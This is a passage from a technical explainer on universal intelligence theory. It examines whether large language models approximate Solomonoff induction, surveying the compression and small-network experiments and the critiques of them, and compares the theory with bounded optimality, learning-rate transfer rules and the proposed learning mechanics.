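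Sutskever's belief in scale was older too. Hsu reports that, as a student, he already believed that networks would improve with more data, and that he persuaded Krizhevsky to tackle ImageNet in 2011. Ideas about compression may have strengthened that belief and encouraged him to apply it to unlabelled text. But researchers at Google had pretrained networks on unlabelled text in 2015, and two other teams published successful pretrained language models in early 2018, before the first GPT. Pretraining would almost certainly have been developed without Kolmogorov complexity, though OpenAI might have been slower to commit to it so heavily.

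This account also concerns Kolmogorov complexity, not AIXI or the intelligence measure. Information theorists and statisticians had long connected learning with compression, and Hinton, Sutskever's supervisor, published a method in 1993 for training networks whose weights have short descriptions. Sutskever could have reached the same view without reading about universal agents.

### What the theory's own architects concede

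*From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind first published in June 2026 and later revised, has 14 authors, including Hutter, Legg and several other contributors to universal AI theory. The paper concedes that modern AI is arguably "not mainly driven" by the theory, and this concession carries more weight than it would from a critic. But the judgement is brief, and the paper doesn't trace particular lines of influence. The word "mainly" is also consistent with some influence through all the routes described above.

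Genewein and colleagues compare the gap between the theory and working algorithms to the gap between thermodynamics and a recipe for building a modern combustion engine. They expect that superintelligent systems may arrive before anyone has fully reconciled the theory with deep learning. But they argue that the theory helps justify training one large model to predict a vast range of data and then adding planning. Hutter recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had looked at neural networks before he thought of AIXI and disliked them as too heuristic. The work that Genewein and colleagues cite to connect such networks with the universal limit dates from 2024, several years after engineers had adopted large-scale prediction for their own reasons.

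## Do large language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Large language models approximate Solomonoff induction in a limited sense. Minimising log loss pushes a network towards the Bayesian mixture of the sources behind its training data, and small networks trained on simple sources match that mixture almost exactly. The mixture would be Solomonoff's if the sources were all the computable ones, with more weight on those that shorter programs can generate. Web text comes from a different set of sources, and nobody has shown that a large language model trained on it comes close to Solomonoff's predictor.

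### From log loss to a Bayesian mixture

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case that large language models approximate Solomonoff induction. In what the researchers call amortised prediction, training does the computationally demanding work of Bayesian updating once, over many tasks, and the trained network then imitates the results in a single pass.

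Suppose every training sequence comes from one of two bent coins, and each coin produces half the sequences. The first coin gives a 1 in 80% of tosses and the second in 20%. The network receives only the ones and zeros. Out of 100 sequences, 50 begin with a 1, 40 from the first coin and 10 from the second. Another 1 follows in 32 of the 40 and in 2 of the 10, so after a single 1, the next symbol is a 1 in 34 cases out of 50, or 68%.

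A prediction of 68% also has the lowest average log loss, 0.904 bits. A prediction of 80%, which would be right if the coin were certainly the first one, has an average loss of 0.962 bits, and a prediction of 50% has a loss of one bit. Bayes' rule gives the same 68%. After one 1, the probability that the coin is the first one is 0.8, so the probability that the next flip is a 1 is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After two 1s the best prediction rises to 76%, and after a 1 and a 0 it is 50%. A network that has learned to make these predictions behaves as if it were inferring which coin it faces, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it and its weights no longer change.

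The general form is an identity from information theory:

$$\text{average log loss}=H(P)+D(P\,\|\,Q)$$

P is the distribution of the training sequences, and Q is the distribution the network predicts. H(P) is the loss that even a predictor that knows P would have. D is the extra loss, in bits, that the network has because Q differs from P, and it is zero only if Q equals P.

In the example, P is an equal mixture of two coins. With more sources, P is a larger mixture in which each source's starting weight is its share of the training data. If random programs on a universal machine produced the data, P would be Solomonoff's M. Genewein and colleagues suggest that books, code and mathematics, whose authors follow an enormous variety of rules, amount to a heavily biased but approximately universal mixture.

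The argument requires a network large enough to represent the mixture, training that finds it, and test data that resemble something in the training data. None of these holds exactly for a language model. Falck and others found that leading models systematically violated a condition that every Bayesian predictor satisfies. Genewein and colleagues cite this work and reply that the theory describes a perfectly trained network and that real ones fall short of it.

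### Small networks against exact calculations

For simple sources, a program can calculate the ideal predictions, so researchers can measure how far a network's predictions are from them. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one small transformer on the two coins above and another on coins with every possible bias, then tested both on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 tosses, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the corresponding exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

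Feder and Urbanke also looked at what happens when the training assumptions fail. In one experiment, each token encoded two independent quantities. They scrambled the labels so that the tokens no longer split into independent parts, and calculated that a Bayesian predictor would keep losing about 2.24 extra bits per token however long the sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the exact predictor was losing 2.30 bits and the transformer 2.31. Matching the ideal predictor's mistakes is much stronger evidence that the network had learned to do the same thing than a good match on familiar data, which could have many explanations.

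Transformers had to be larger to learn harder structure. When the labels hid the two quantities and the code changed with every sequence, two-layer transformers had an extra loss of about 0.14 bits per token, compared with 0.038 for exact Bayes. Eight-layer transformers with more training reduced this to 0.040.

The mechanism is partly understood. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, works out the conditions under which the weighted average in attention is exactly a Bayesian average over possible sources of information. This average can still lose information that the prediction needs. If two equally likely sources have the values −1 and +1, their average is 0, and the network can no longer distinguish this case from one with a single source of value 0.

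In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on data sources for which the exact solution is context tree weighting, the prediction method inside MC-AIXI-CTW. Their largest transformers matched it on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 symbols the transformers failed badly, while context tree weighting works at any length. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, did much better than transformers on the longer sequences. Bayesian theory provides no guarantees outside the training distribution, so performance there depends on the network's design.

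### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues also tried to build the universal mixture itself. They generated random programs in a variant of BF, the tiny language that Legg and Veness had used for their intelligence test, and ran each for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells. They then trained the networks to predict the programs' outputs, using about 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols. They prove that this procedure converges to a rescaled version of Solomonoff's predictor if data, program length and running time are unlimited and the network can learn whatever the data contain.

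Most random programs print something trivial, so "Learning Universal Predictors" samples programs from a distribution that favours plausible code, which raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137. The paper proves that the mixture stays universal as long as every program has a nonzero probability of being sampled, because changing the distribution amounts to choosing another reference machine.

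Larger networks predicted the programs' outputs better. Nobody can calculate the ideal score, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with the number of bits needed to specify the program behind each sequence, after removing its useless instructions. All the networks beat this figure. This is a lenient test because Solomonoff's predictor would also beat it, by counting every other program that prints the same sequence. Training on random programs slightly raised the transformers' accuracy on 15 unfamiliar tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge they cannot guarantee that their networks have anything like Solomonoff's universality.

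In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) replaced the programs with neural networks with random weights. Such a network turns a string of random characters into one that is still partly random but has patterns, such as recurring characters. Passing the output through further random networks can add more complex patterns. Bloem proves that, with a suitable choice of networks, the result approaches the universal distribution as the number of passes and the length of the strings grow.

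A transformer trained only on this material did better than chance at predicting six simple data sets it had never seen, and larger versions did better still. It beat a statistical model that uses up to five previous characters on some of the data sets but not others. Further training on real data, including language and code, went faster and generalised better after this preparation. Bloem describes the method as a way of using extra computation to make up for scarce data.

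### Language models as compressors

Large language models train on human text, and there is no exact solution to compare them with. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested them indirectly by using them to compress images and sound. The model processes a file in chunks of 2,048 bytes and gives probabilities for each next byte, which a standard coding method uses to compress the file. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can adapt to the data only by using patterns within the current chunk.

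The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, from figures that Genewein and colleagues reproduce. The last column includes the model's weights in the compressed size, for one gigabyte of text.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Audio | Text plus weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general) | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 48.1 |
| PNG (images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 80.6 |
| FLAC (audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 88.9 |
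| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla, which was trained mainly on text, compressed images better than PNG and audio better than FLAC. The original paper's abstract gives even better figures for it, 43.4% of the uncompressed size for images and 16.4% for audio. A small transformer also trained on text more than doubled the size of both the images and the audio. The larger models were somehow able to pick up patterns in unfamiliar data. The short chunks used in the test favour them somewhat, because a program like gzip needs more data to build up its dictionary.

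The models do worse in the last column because Kolmogorov complexity counts the whole program, and Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for a better balance between model size and compression by training small models on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio. Models with up to 20 million weights beat the standard compressors even with the weights included, but they generally did poorly on kinds of data they had not trained on. The ability to compress unfamiliar data seems to appear somewhere between 20 million and a billion weights, but nobody yet knows exactly where or why.

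Counting the weights toward the compressed size makes sense for a single file but is unnecessary for the training data. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) explains that the sender can transmit the training program instead of the trained network. The receiver starts with an untrained network, decodes the first batch of data, trains on it, and uses the improved network to decode the next. The program is short, so the total log loss during training is close to an upper bound on the complexity of the data. Ordinary training is therefore a search for a short description of the data, though this doesn't show how far that description is from the shortest.

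*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) objects that compression tests of this kind mostly detect repetition and uneven frequencies. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and a predictor can exploit that without finding a program that generates the image. The paper proposes comparing sequences that look equally random statistically but differ in the length of their shortest programs. The binary digits of the square root of a randomly chosen seven-digit number would be a suitable test. They have no obvious statistical pattern, but a short program prints them, so Solomonoff's predictor would learn them. Compressing photographs well does not show that a language model could learn such a sequence.

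### A preference for simple solutions

When data are limited, many rules fit them equally well, and a network's bias determines which one it learns. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite several studies finding that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, and note that this bias is convenient for approximating Solomonoff induction. Micah Goldblum and others reported in 2023 that language models tend to generate sequences of low complexity even before any training. They argued that this bias matches real-world data, which are far simpler than data drawn at random.

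Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that a soft preference for simple solutions explains much of what seems mysterious about deep learning, such as why networks with more weights than training examples still generalise. He relies on a standard bound. If a trained network compresses to b bits and has seen n independent examples, its error rate on new examples is very unlikely to exceed its error rate in training by more than about

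$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2}{2n}}$$

With a million bits and 100 million examples, the difference is at most about six percentage points. The bound holds for any code fixed before the data are seen, so it supports simplicity as measured by that code and does not require a universal prior. The experiments have a similar limitation because researchers use an ordinary compressor in place of Kolmogorov complexity, and Zenil and colleagues regard this as weak evidence about program length. A network can prefer repetitive strings without giving every program a weight that halves with each extra bit.

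### Does Wan and Mei's proof assume its conclusion?

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) makes the strongest claim. It presents a proof that training a language model approximates the universal prior and that the model's next-token predictions approximate Solomonoff induction.

Wan and Mei use the model to compress a text x into a string of bits. A program containing this string, the number of decoding steps and a random seed can rebuild x and then use the model to continue it. Each seed gives a different program. They add up $2^{-\ell}$ over these programs, where ℓ is a program's length, and call the total $\overline M(x)$. These are only some of the programs whose output begins with x, so $\overline M(x)$ is at most M(x). A model with lower log loss compresses x into fewer bits, which raises $\overline M(x)$ towards M(x).

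The proof then replaces M with $\overline M$ in the formula for predictions:

$$\frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}\approx\frac{\overline M(x1)}{\overline M(x)}$$

The earlier steps don't justify this. Suppose M(x) is 0.010 and M(x1) is 0.009, so Solomonoff's predictor gives a 1 a probability of 90%. If $\overline M$ is 0.001 for x and 0.0001 for x1, it stays within both upper limits but gives a 1 a probability of only 10%. Zenil and colleagues report that a later version of Wan and Mei's work explicitly assumes that $\overline M$ is close to M. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption.

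Wan and Mei's estimate of the code length makes the assumption hard to accept. It adds two bits per token to the log loss, so $\overline M(x)$ shrinks by a factor of four per token relative to the probability the language model gives x. M gives x at least a constant fraction of the probability that any given computable predictor does. After 1,000 tokens, $\overline M$ is therefore smaller than M by a factor of at least roughly $2^{2000}$, up to a constant. A better code would avoid this by encoding the text as a whole, which adds only about two bits in total. But $\overline M$ would then be close to M only if the language model predicted nearly as well as M, which is what the proof was meant to establish.

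The construction also uses only one property of language models, that they assign probabilities. A predictor that gave every token the same probability would produce programs of the same kind and satisfy the same inequality. Wan and Mei don't count the bits needed to describe the model's weights, because they build the weights into the reference machine. For 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, this omits about 1.1 trillion bits. This choice is open to Sterkenburg's objection that any computable predictor approximates Solomonoff's if one may choose the reference machine to suit it.

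### Fitting data and weighing programs

Zenil and colleagues argue that log loss rewards a network for matching whatever data it receives. The loss does not list programs or weight them by length, and more computing power only brings the network closer to matching the data. They do not rule out that a network could learn something like Solomonoff induction, but they argue that this ability must come from the data, the architecture or some further procedure.

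They base this on the same identity that Genewein and colleagues use. Both groups accept that a perfectly trained network reproduces the distribution behind its training data. They also accept that the random programs in Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments supplied the universal prior. Whether web text also supplies it remains an open question.

Web text weights programs differently from Solomonoff's prior. A rule that people often write about takes up a large share of the web however long its shortest program is, while a short program whose output nobody has published has no share at all. This difference matters less than it seems, because it amounts to another choice of reference machine as long as no program is left out. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, reaches a similar view by considering training. He objects that Solomonoff induction predicts a single sequence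 and has no natural way to learn from a collection of documents. Joining the documents end to end may add patterns that none of them contains, for instance if somebody has sorted them. Young instead spreads the prior over all reference machines and updates it on each document. He proves that the result is again a Solomonoff predictor for some machine. In this account, training on a data set selects the reference machine, which the original theory leaves open.

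The main difficulty is that large language models leave out programs that Solomonoff induction covers. Human text does not include the output of every program, and a transformer with a fixed context cannot run them all. Genewein and colleagues concede both points and call the remaining gap large.

Zenil and colleagues tried to show the value of searching programs directly. They took 48 patterns from a class of 11,250, revealed the first 16 bits of each and scored predictions of the next 64. A small transformer got 54% right, barely better than guessing. A mixture weighted by program length got 65%, and one that weighted all the compatible patterns equally got 75%. The experiment is weak evidence about language models, because this transformer had trained only on the 16 visible bits, whereas the program-search methods started with a list that contained the answer. The higher score for equal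 weighting also suggests that the list helped more than the preference for short programs.

### Twenty-six models against a simple code

In their second experiment, Zenil and colleagues tested real language models. They defined 177,591 simple rules for producing streams of the digits 0, 1 and 2, such as repeating a block of up to five digits or computing each digit from the previous two. They then fed streams of digits to 26 versions of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and other series, with 0.8 to 35 billion weights, and recorded the probability each version gave to each possible next digit.

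They compared the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which predicts only from how often each digit has appeared. This code extends the counting rule used in MC-AIXI-CTW to three symbols. A mixture that gives the code a tenth of its starting weight can trail it by at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, on any stream. After 24 digits, every model exceeded this limit on its worst stream, with the best model trailing the code by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128.

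These are poor results. A predictor that ignored the stream and gave each digit a probability of one third would use 38 bits for 24 digits. The KT code uses at least 5.6 bits, which is its length when a single digit repeats, so this predictor would never exceed the KT code by more than about 32 bits. On its worst stream, the median model exceeded it by more than that, so the model must have made confident predictions that turned out wrong.

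But a model that misses the allowance could still approximate Solomonoff induction. The 3.32 bits apply to a mixture that gives the KT code a tenth of its weight, while Solomonoff's predictor gives the code a weight that depends on the length of its shortest program. If that program takes 50 bits on the reference machine, the allowance is about 50 bits and the median model passes. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model might stay within a larger allowance, and they followed some of the streams to 256 digits to check. The three models closest to the 3.32-bit allowance settled at 7 to 13 bits behind. Three others kept falling further behind, which is stronger evidence against them because no fixed allowance covers a deficit that keeps growing. Their deficits could still stop growing after 256 digits.

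In 80 of 91 cases, statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that the models' predictions came from some weighting of the 177,591 rules, because the models gave some probability to continuations that none of the rules produces. Solomonoff's predictor would fail the same test, since it includes every other program too.

The experiment also did not show that scale helps or hurts. Larger models looked more like a mixture weighted by program length in one family and less like one in another. Putting a space after each digit changed the pattern. The measurement also discards any probability a model gives to anything other than the three digits, which was 83% for one model. Bare streams of digits are unusual input for a language model, so the test may partly measure how the model reacts to them.

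### Models that reason and run code

Some of the 26 models had been trained to reason, but Zenil and colleagues read their next-digit probabilities before the models could write any working. A system that can write and run code could list all 177,591 rules, discard those that don't fit the stream, and predict from the rest. It would be using the same mixture that the researchers took as their reference. The test therefore applies to a single pass through a network and doesn't show what a reasoning system with tools can do. Zenil and colleagues partly accept this. They describe Fable and Astra, two systems from leading developers, as no longer purely statistical because they also build explicit models such as programs. They think these systems are better candidates for this kind of induction, though still limited.

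A single pass through a neural network can replace a surprising amount of search. Genewein and colleagues describe a transformer with 270 million weights that learned from 10 million games to imitate how Stockfish, a leading chess engine, scores positions. Without looking ahead, it solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles and earned a tournament rating of 2299. Stockfish, searching for 50 milliseconds per move, solved 99.8% and had a rating of 2711.

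Learning can also make search faster. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* applies this idea to Levin search, whose running time doubles with each additional bit in the solution's length. A learner that has seen many solved problems can give short names to recurring pieces of code, which shortens every later solution that uses them. A language model that proposes plausible programs and tests them works similarly, and seems closer to universal induction than next-token prediction alone.

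However, a system trained only by passive prediction can draw false conclusions from its own actions. Suppose a model has learned from recordings of an expert who could see which of two doors hid a prize. In the recordings, the expert's choice of the left door is strong evidence that the prize is there. A model that imitates the expert without seeing the prize may pick the left door at random, then treat its own choice as evidence that the prize is behind it. Genewein and colleagues call this a causal delusion. The remedy is to let the system act during training and observe the consequences, as reinforcement learning does.

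### Has the theory changed how anyone trains a model?

The theory has influenced practical work at small scale. Bloem's method comes directly from the theory of the universal distribution. The Hutter Prize originally inspired Liao and Gu's network for ARC-AGI puzzles, which trains only on the puzzle it is solving. Barth and von Petersenn (2025), in *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*, combine ideas from Solomonoff induction with pruning, which removes unneeded weights, to help networks generalise. Wan and Mei used their account to choose worked examples for prompts, and found that examples on which the model had low confidence improved its classification of spam, emotions and news. Their method does not change how the model is trained.

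None of these is a leading language model. Genewein and colleagues recommend large networks and diverse data, which developers were already using for practical reasons.

Although this explanation came late, its Bayesian half has led to new predictions. Feder and Urbanke calculated how a transformer would fail on scrambled labels before they measured it, and the same reasoning gives builders little reason to expect a network to do well on data unlike its training set. These predictions need only a mixture over the training sources, so they don't depend on Solomonoff's prior. The universal half leads to a bolder prediction, that training on the output of random programs should help with almost any later task. Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed mixing such output into the training data of large models, and Bloem's results are an encouraging start. If such output could replace a substantial share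 of the text that a leading model needs, the theory would have contributed a training method as well as an explanation.

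## Which kinds of theory help to build, forecast or secure general AI?

No single theory has done all three jobs. Engineers have benefited most from narrow theories about neural networks, such as the rules for transferring training settings from a small model to a large one. Forecasters rely on scaling laws, which researchers have fitted to measurements but cannot yet derive. Universal intelligence theory has been most useful for security, where AIXI serves as a model of an agent that pursues reward with unlimited skill. The theory also sets an upper limit on what any agent can achieve, but nobody can calculate that limit, so engineers can do little with it.

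### The comparison with steam engines

The history of engines supports part of Genewein and colleagues' comparison between universal intelligence theory and thermodynamics. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of English mines by 1712, and James Watt patented a design that used much less fuel in 1769. Sadi Carnot published his theory of the best possible heat engine in 1824, when steam engines had been in use for over a century. In the 1890s, Rudolf Diesel tried to build an engine as close to Carnot's ideal as possible. He had to abandon the ideal cycle, but his 1897 engine turned about 26% of the fuel's energy into work, a much larger share than the steam engines of the time did.

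In its modern form, Carnot's limit is

$$\text{efficiency}\le 1-\frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, the limit is 21%. For steam at 200°C it is 38%. Two thermometer readings therefore tell an engineer how far an engine falls short and that hotter steam would raise the ceiling.

Nobody can calculate the universal intelligence score of AIXI or of a real system, so researchers can't use the theory to tell how much a system could still improve or which changes would improve it. A limit can be useful even without a method for reaching it. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved how fast a noisy channel can carry messages with almost no errors, but he gave no practical code that reached that speed. Engineers could still calculate the limit, so they knew how far short of it their codes fell, and in 1993 they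 came close to it with turbo codes.

Genewein and colleagues mostly use the limit more modestly, as a reason to think of intelligence as a scale that continues far beyond people. They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a whole training procedure, not a finished model. A specialised procedure may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI must eventually win as the set grows to cover more kinds of task. They concede that the known limits, including those from physics and logic, don't easily settle whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as "curing" ageing. Limits that account for computing time are more informative about real machines. An example is the theorem that rules out efficient universal prediction if one-way functions exist.

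### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian argued that AI had chosen the wrong ideal. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action immediately, which is impossible because working out the action takes time. Researchers had therefore settled for programs that eventually find the right action, but a chess program of this kind may take $10^{50}$ times too long to choose a move. A program could also decide how long to think about each move, but doing this well is often harder than choosing the move.

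Their alternative, bounded optimality, applies to the program as a whole. For a machine M in an environment E, the bounded-optimal program is

$$l^*=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M}V(l,M,E)$$

where $\mathcal L_M$ is the set of programs the machine can run, and V is the value of the resulting behaviour, including the cost of any delay.

Russell and Subramanian illustrated their results with an automated mail sorter. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a letter passes every second. One program reads an address in 0.9 seconds and gets 96% right, while another would get 99% right but needs three seconds. The slower program always answers after the letter has gone, so the faster one is bounded-optimal. On a machine four times as fast, the slower program takes 0.75 seconds and becomes the better choice.

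They also defined a looser standard, which a program meets if it does as well as the best one when run on a machine that is faster by a constant factor. A program can meet this standard even when the deadline is unknown. The machine runs versions of the program designed for one second, two seconds, four seconds and so on in turn, and keeps the latest finished answer. If the deadline comes after 14 seconds, the four-second version has finished and the eight-second version hasn't. The last finished version always had more than a quarter of the available time, so on a machine four times as fast this method does at least as well as a program that knew the deadline. A factor of four is practical, unlike the factor of $2^{\ell}$ in Levin search.

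Bounded optimality still gave builders few practical methods. The definition identifies the best program but gives no way to find it among an enormous number of candidates. The proofs cover simple machines for which the search is manageable. The designer also has to specify the environment, and new hardware can change which program is best. Engineers do solve small versions of the problem by experiment. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, looked for the best size of language model for a given computing budget.

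### Networks that memorise random labels

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule that fits known examples will also work on new ones. In the classical theory, this depends on the number of examples and the variety of rules the learner can choose from. A learner with few rules to choose from is unlikely to fit many examples by luck, so a good fit is evidence that the rule will work on new ones. This theory guided the design of support vector machines, which were among the leading methods before deep learning.

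In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and others showed that the classical answer fails for neural networks. They replaced the labels in standard image collections with random ones, which left no pattern to learn. Ordinary networks fitted the random labels perfectly with no change to the training settings. On new images from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, these networks got 90% wrong, the same as guessing. The same kind of network does well on new images when trained on the real labels.

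A guarantee that depends only on the network's design and the number of images must be the same for real and random labels. With random labels, the test error exceeds the training error by 90 percentage points, so the guarantee has to allow a difference at least that large, which makes it useless for the real labels. Zhang and others also tested regularisation, a group of techniques that discourage complicated solutions. These sometimes helped, but they were neither necessary nor sufficient for good results on new images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle as a learner that generalises well even though the set of rules it can choose from is not simple.

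One solution is to measure the trained network instead of everything its design could have learned, as the compression bound that Andrew Gordon Wilson relies on does. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and a random choice among ten labels carries 3.3 bits, so a network that has memorised random labels for all of them should need at least about 166,000 bits. The bound then allows a gap of more than 100 percentage points between training and test error, as it should for a network that has only memorised. If a network trained on the real labels could be compressed to 10,000 bits, the bound would be 26 points, which is loose but still informative. However, a builder learns how far a network compresses only after training it, so the bound is more useful for explaining a network's success than for designing one.

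### Rahimi and LeCun

The gap between theory and practice led to a public argument in December 2017. Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher accepting an award with Benjamin Recht for a ten-year-old paper, told the field's largest conference that machine learning had become alchemy. He acknowledged that alchemists had advanced metallurgy, glassmaking and dyeing. But he thought methods nobody understood were good enough for sharing photographs, not for systems that affect health care and public debate. He asked researchers for simple experiments and theorems that would explain why their methods worked.

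Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied online that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding was valuable, but argued that engineers usually invent things before anyone can explain them. His examples included the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane. He also warned that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for years for lack of theory, even though the networks worked.

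One of Rahimi's complaints was about batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the numbers passing between layers. Its inventors believed it sped up training by keeping the distribution of those numbers stable. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and others disturbed the distribution after each rescaling, and the networks still trained faster than those without batch normalisation. The accepted explanation was probably wrong, but builders had lost little by believing it.

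LeCun was right that inventions usually come before their explanations, but this doesn't answer Rahimi's worry about reliability. An engineer can speed up a training run by trying techniques and measuring the results, but needs to know why a system works to guarantee that it won't fail in untested situations.

### From small models to large ones

Rules for transferring training settings from small models to large ones are the best recent example of theory helping builders directly. Engineers have to choose a learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each training step. The best rate normally falls as a network gets wider (has more neurons per layer), so the best rate for a small model may be wrong for a large one. Trying many rates on the large model is far too expensive.

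The reason is how a neuron adds up its inputs. Before training, the weights are random and their effects partly cancel, so the size of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. A training step changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of the changes add up in proportion to the number of inputs. Suppose a step changes the sum by 0.001 per input. With 256 inputs, the total change is 0.26. With 8,192 inputs, it is 8.2, which could easily wreck training. Making the weight changes 32 times smaller brings the total back to 0.26.

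Greg Yang and others worked out such corrections for every layer. As Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, explain, their framework writes the learning rate as

$$\eta=\eta_0\cdot(\text{width})^{c}$$

and finds the exponent c for which training still behaves sensibly as the width goes to infinity. Every workable choice leads to one of two outcomes. Either the network's internal features stay almost as they were before training, or they adapt to the data. Useful networks need to adapt, which settles the choice. Under the resulting rules, known as μP, the best $\eta_0$ hardly changes with width, so an engineer can find it on a small model and reuse it.

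In 2022 Yang and others tuned the training settings on a model with 40 million weights, then used them to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took only 7% as much compute as training the large model, which beat the published results for a GPT-3 of that size.

A similar rule applies to the batch size, the number of examples the network processes before each weight change. An engineer who makes the batch four times as large can also multiply the learning rate by four with plain gradient descent, or by two with the adaptive methods commonly used to train language models.

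The theory behind μP makes an existing design much cheaper to scale up, but it doesn't settle larger decisions, such as which architecture to use and what data to train on. The theory describes very wide networks, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why hyperparameters transfer so well at ordinary widths.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues believe that results like μP are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They want it to describe training the way physics describes motion, by predicting overall quantities without following each of a network's billions of weights. They find evidence for it in five bodies of work.

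| Body of work | Example of a result | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Models simple enough to solve exactly | Networks made only of linear steps learn the strongest patterns first | A general solvable model of deep, nonlinear learning |
| Simplifying limits | Very wide networks keep or change their features depending on how their output is scaled | Proof that real networks approximate infinite ones |
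| Empirical laws | Loss falls as a power of model size, data and computing power | A way to predict the exponents |
| Theories of training settings | μP | Rules for the remaining settings |
| Behaviour shared by different systems | Different image generators turn the same noise into nearly the same picture | An agreed way to measure similarity |

A simple calculation helps explain one of the empirical laws. If the loss is shaped like a valley, $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$, where x is the distance from the bottom and λ is the sharpness of the curve, then each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. When λ is 100 and η is 0.01, x reaches zero in one step. If η is raised to 0.03, each step multiplies x by −2, so the network jumps across the valley and lands twice as far from the bottom. Training diverges in this way whenever λ is greater than 2/η.

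When researchers trained real networks on all the data at once, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η and then stayed close to it. At a learning rate η of 0.02, for example, it should settle near 100. Later work explained that training doesn't diverge because the oscillations push the networks towards flatter parts of the loss, which brings the sharpness down again. It is still unclear why the sharpness rises in realistic networks.

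Simon and colleagues set seven requirements for the finished theory. It should start from the basic equations of training, make mathematical statements, predict measurements, and cover the training process, internal representations and final weights together. It should also be intuitive, useful to engineers and explicit about where it breaks down. Universal intelligence theory is mathematical, and its Bayesian half has predicted how small transformers behave, but it explains little about the training process or the weights.

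They are sympathetic to the idea that learning is compression and expect some version of it to hold, but they object that nobody has shown how a network's architecture and training produce the compression. They also leave open which kind of complexity, if any, networks tend to minimise. Candidates include Kolmogorov complexity and the size of the weights.

For forecasting, the most important gap is that theory does not yet predict the exponents in scaling laws. A forecaster can extend a fitted curve, but nobody can say when it should bend without knowing what produces the exponent. Simon and colleagues think predicting the exponents before anyone trains the models would be a decisive test of any theory of scaling laws. They expect problems like this to be solved within a decade.

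Some sceptics argue that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that breakthroughs will probably come from people working with AI, and that human oversight requires a theory people can read. Oversight still requires such a theory, but the prediction about breakthroughs looks less certain after a year in which, as Genewein and colleagues note, AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch.

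### Information for an observer with limited time

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) still measures information by program length but drops the assumption that computation is unlimited. By the usual definition, AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned almost nothing about chess. It trained only on games against itself, so the rules of chess and the training program, both short, determine everything it knows. Yet its network holds megabytes of information and plays better than any person.

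Their measure allows only programs that run within a time limit T. Among these, it picks the program P* that gives the shortest total description of the data X:

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\Big\{|P|+\mathbf E\big[-\log_2P(X)\big]\Big\}$$

$\mathcal P_T$ is the set of allowed programs. The length of P*, |P*|, is the data's epiplexity, which is the amount of structure an observer with that much time can extract. The other term measures what still looks random to that observer.

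When an encryption program stretches a short secret key into a million bits, those bits have low Kolmogorov complexity. By the new measure, they contain about a million bits of randomness and almost no structure for an observer who can't break the encryption. Finzi and colleagues prove this for any secure generator and any observer limited to efficient computation.

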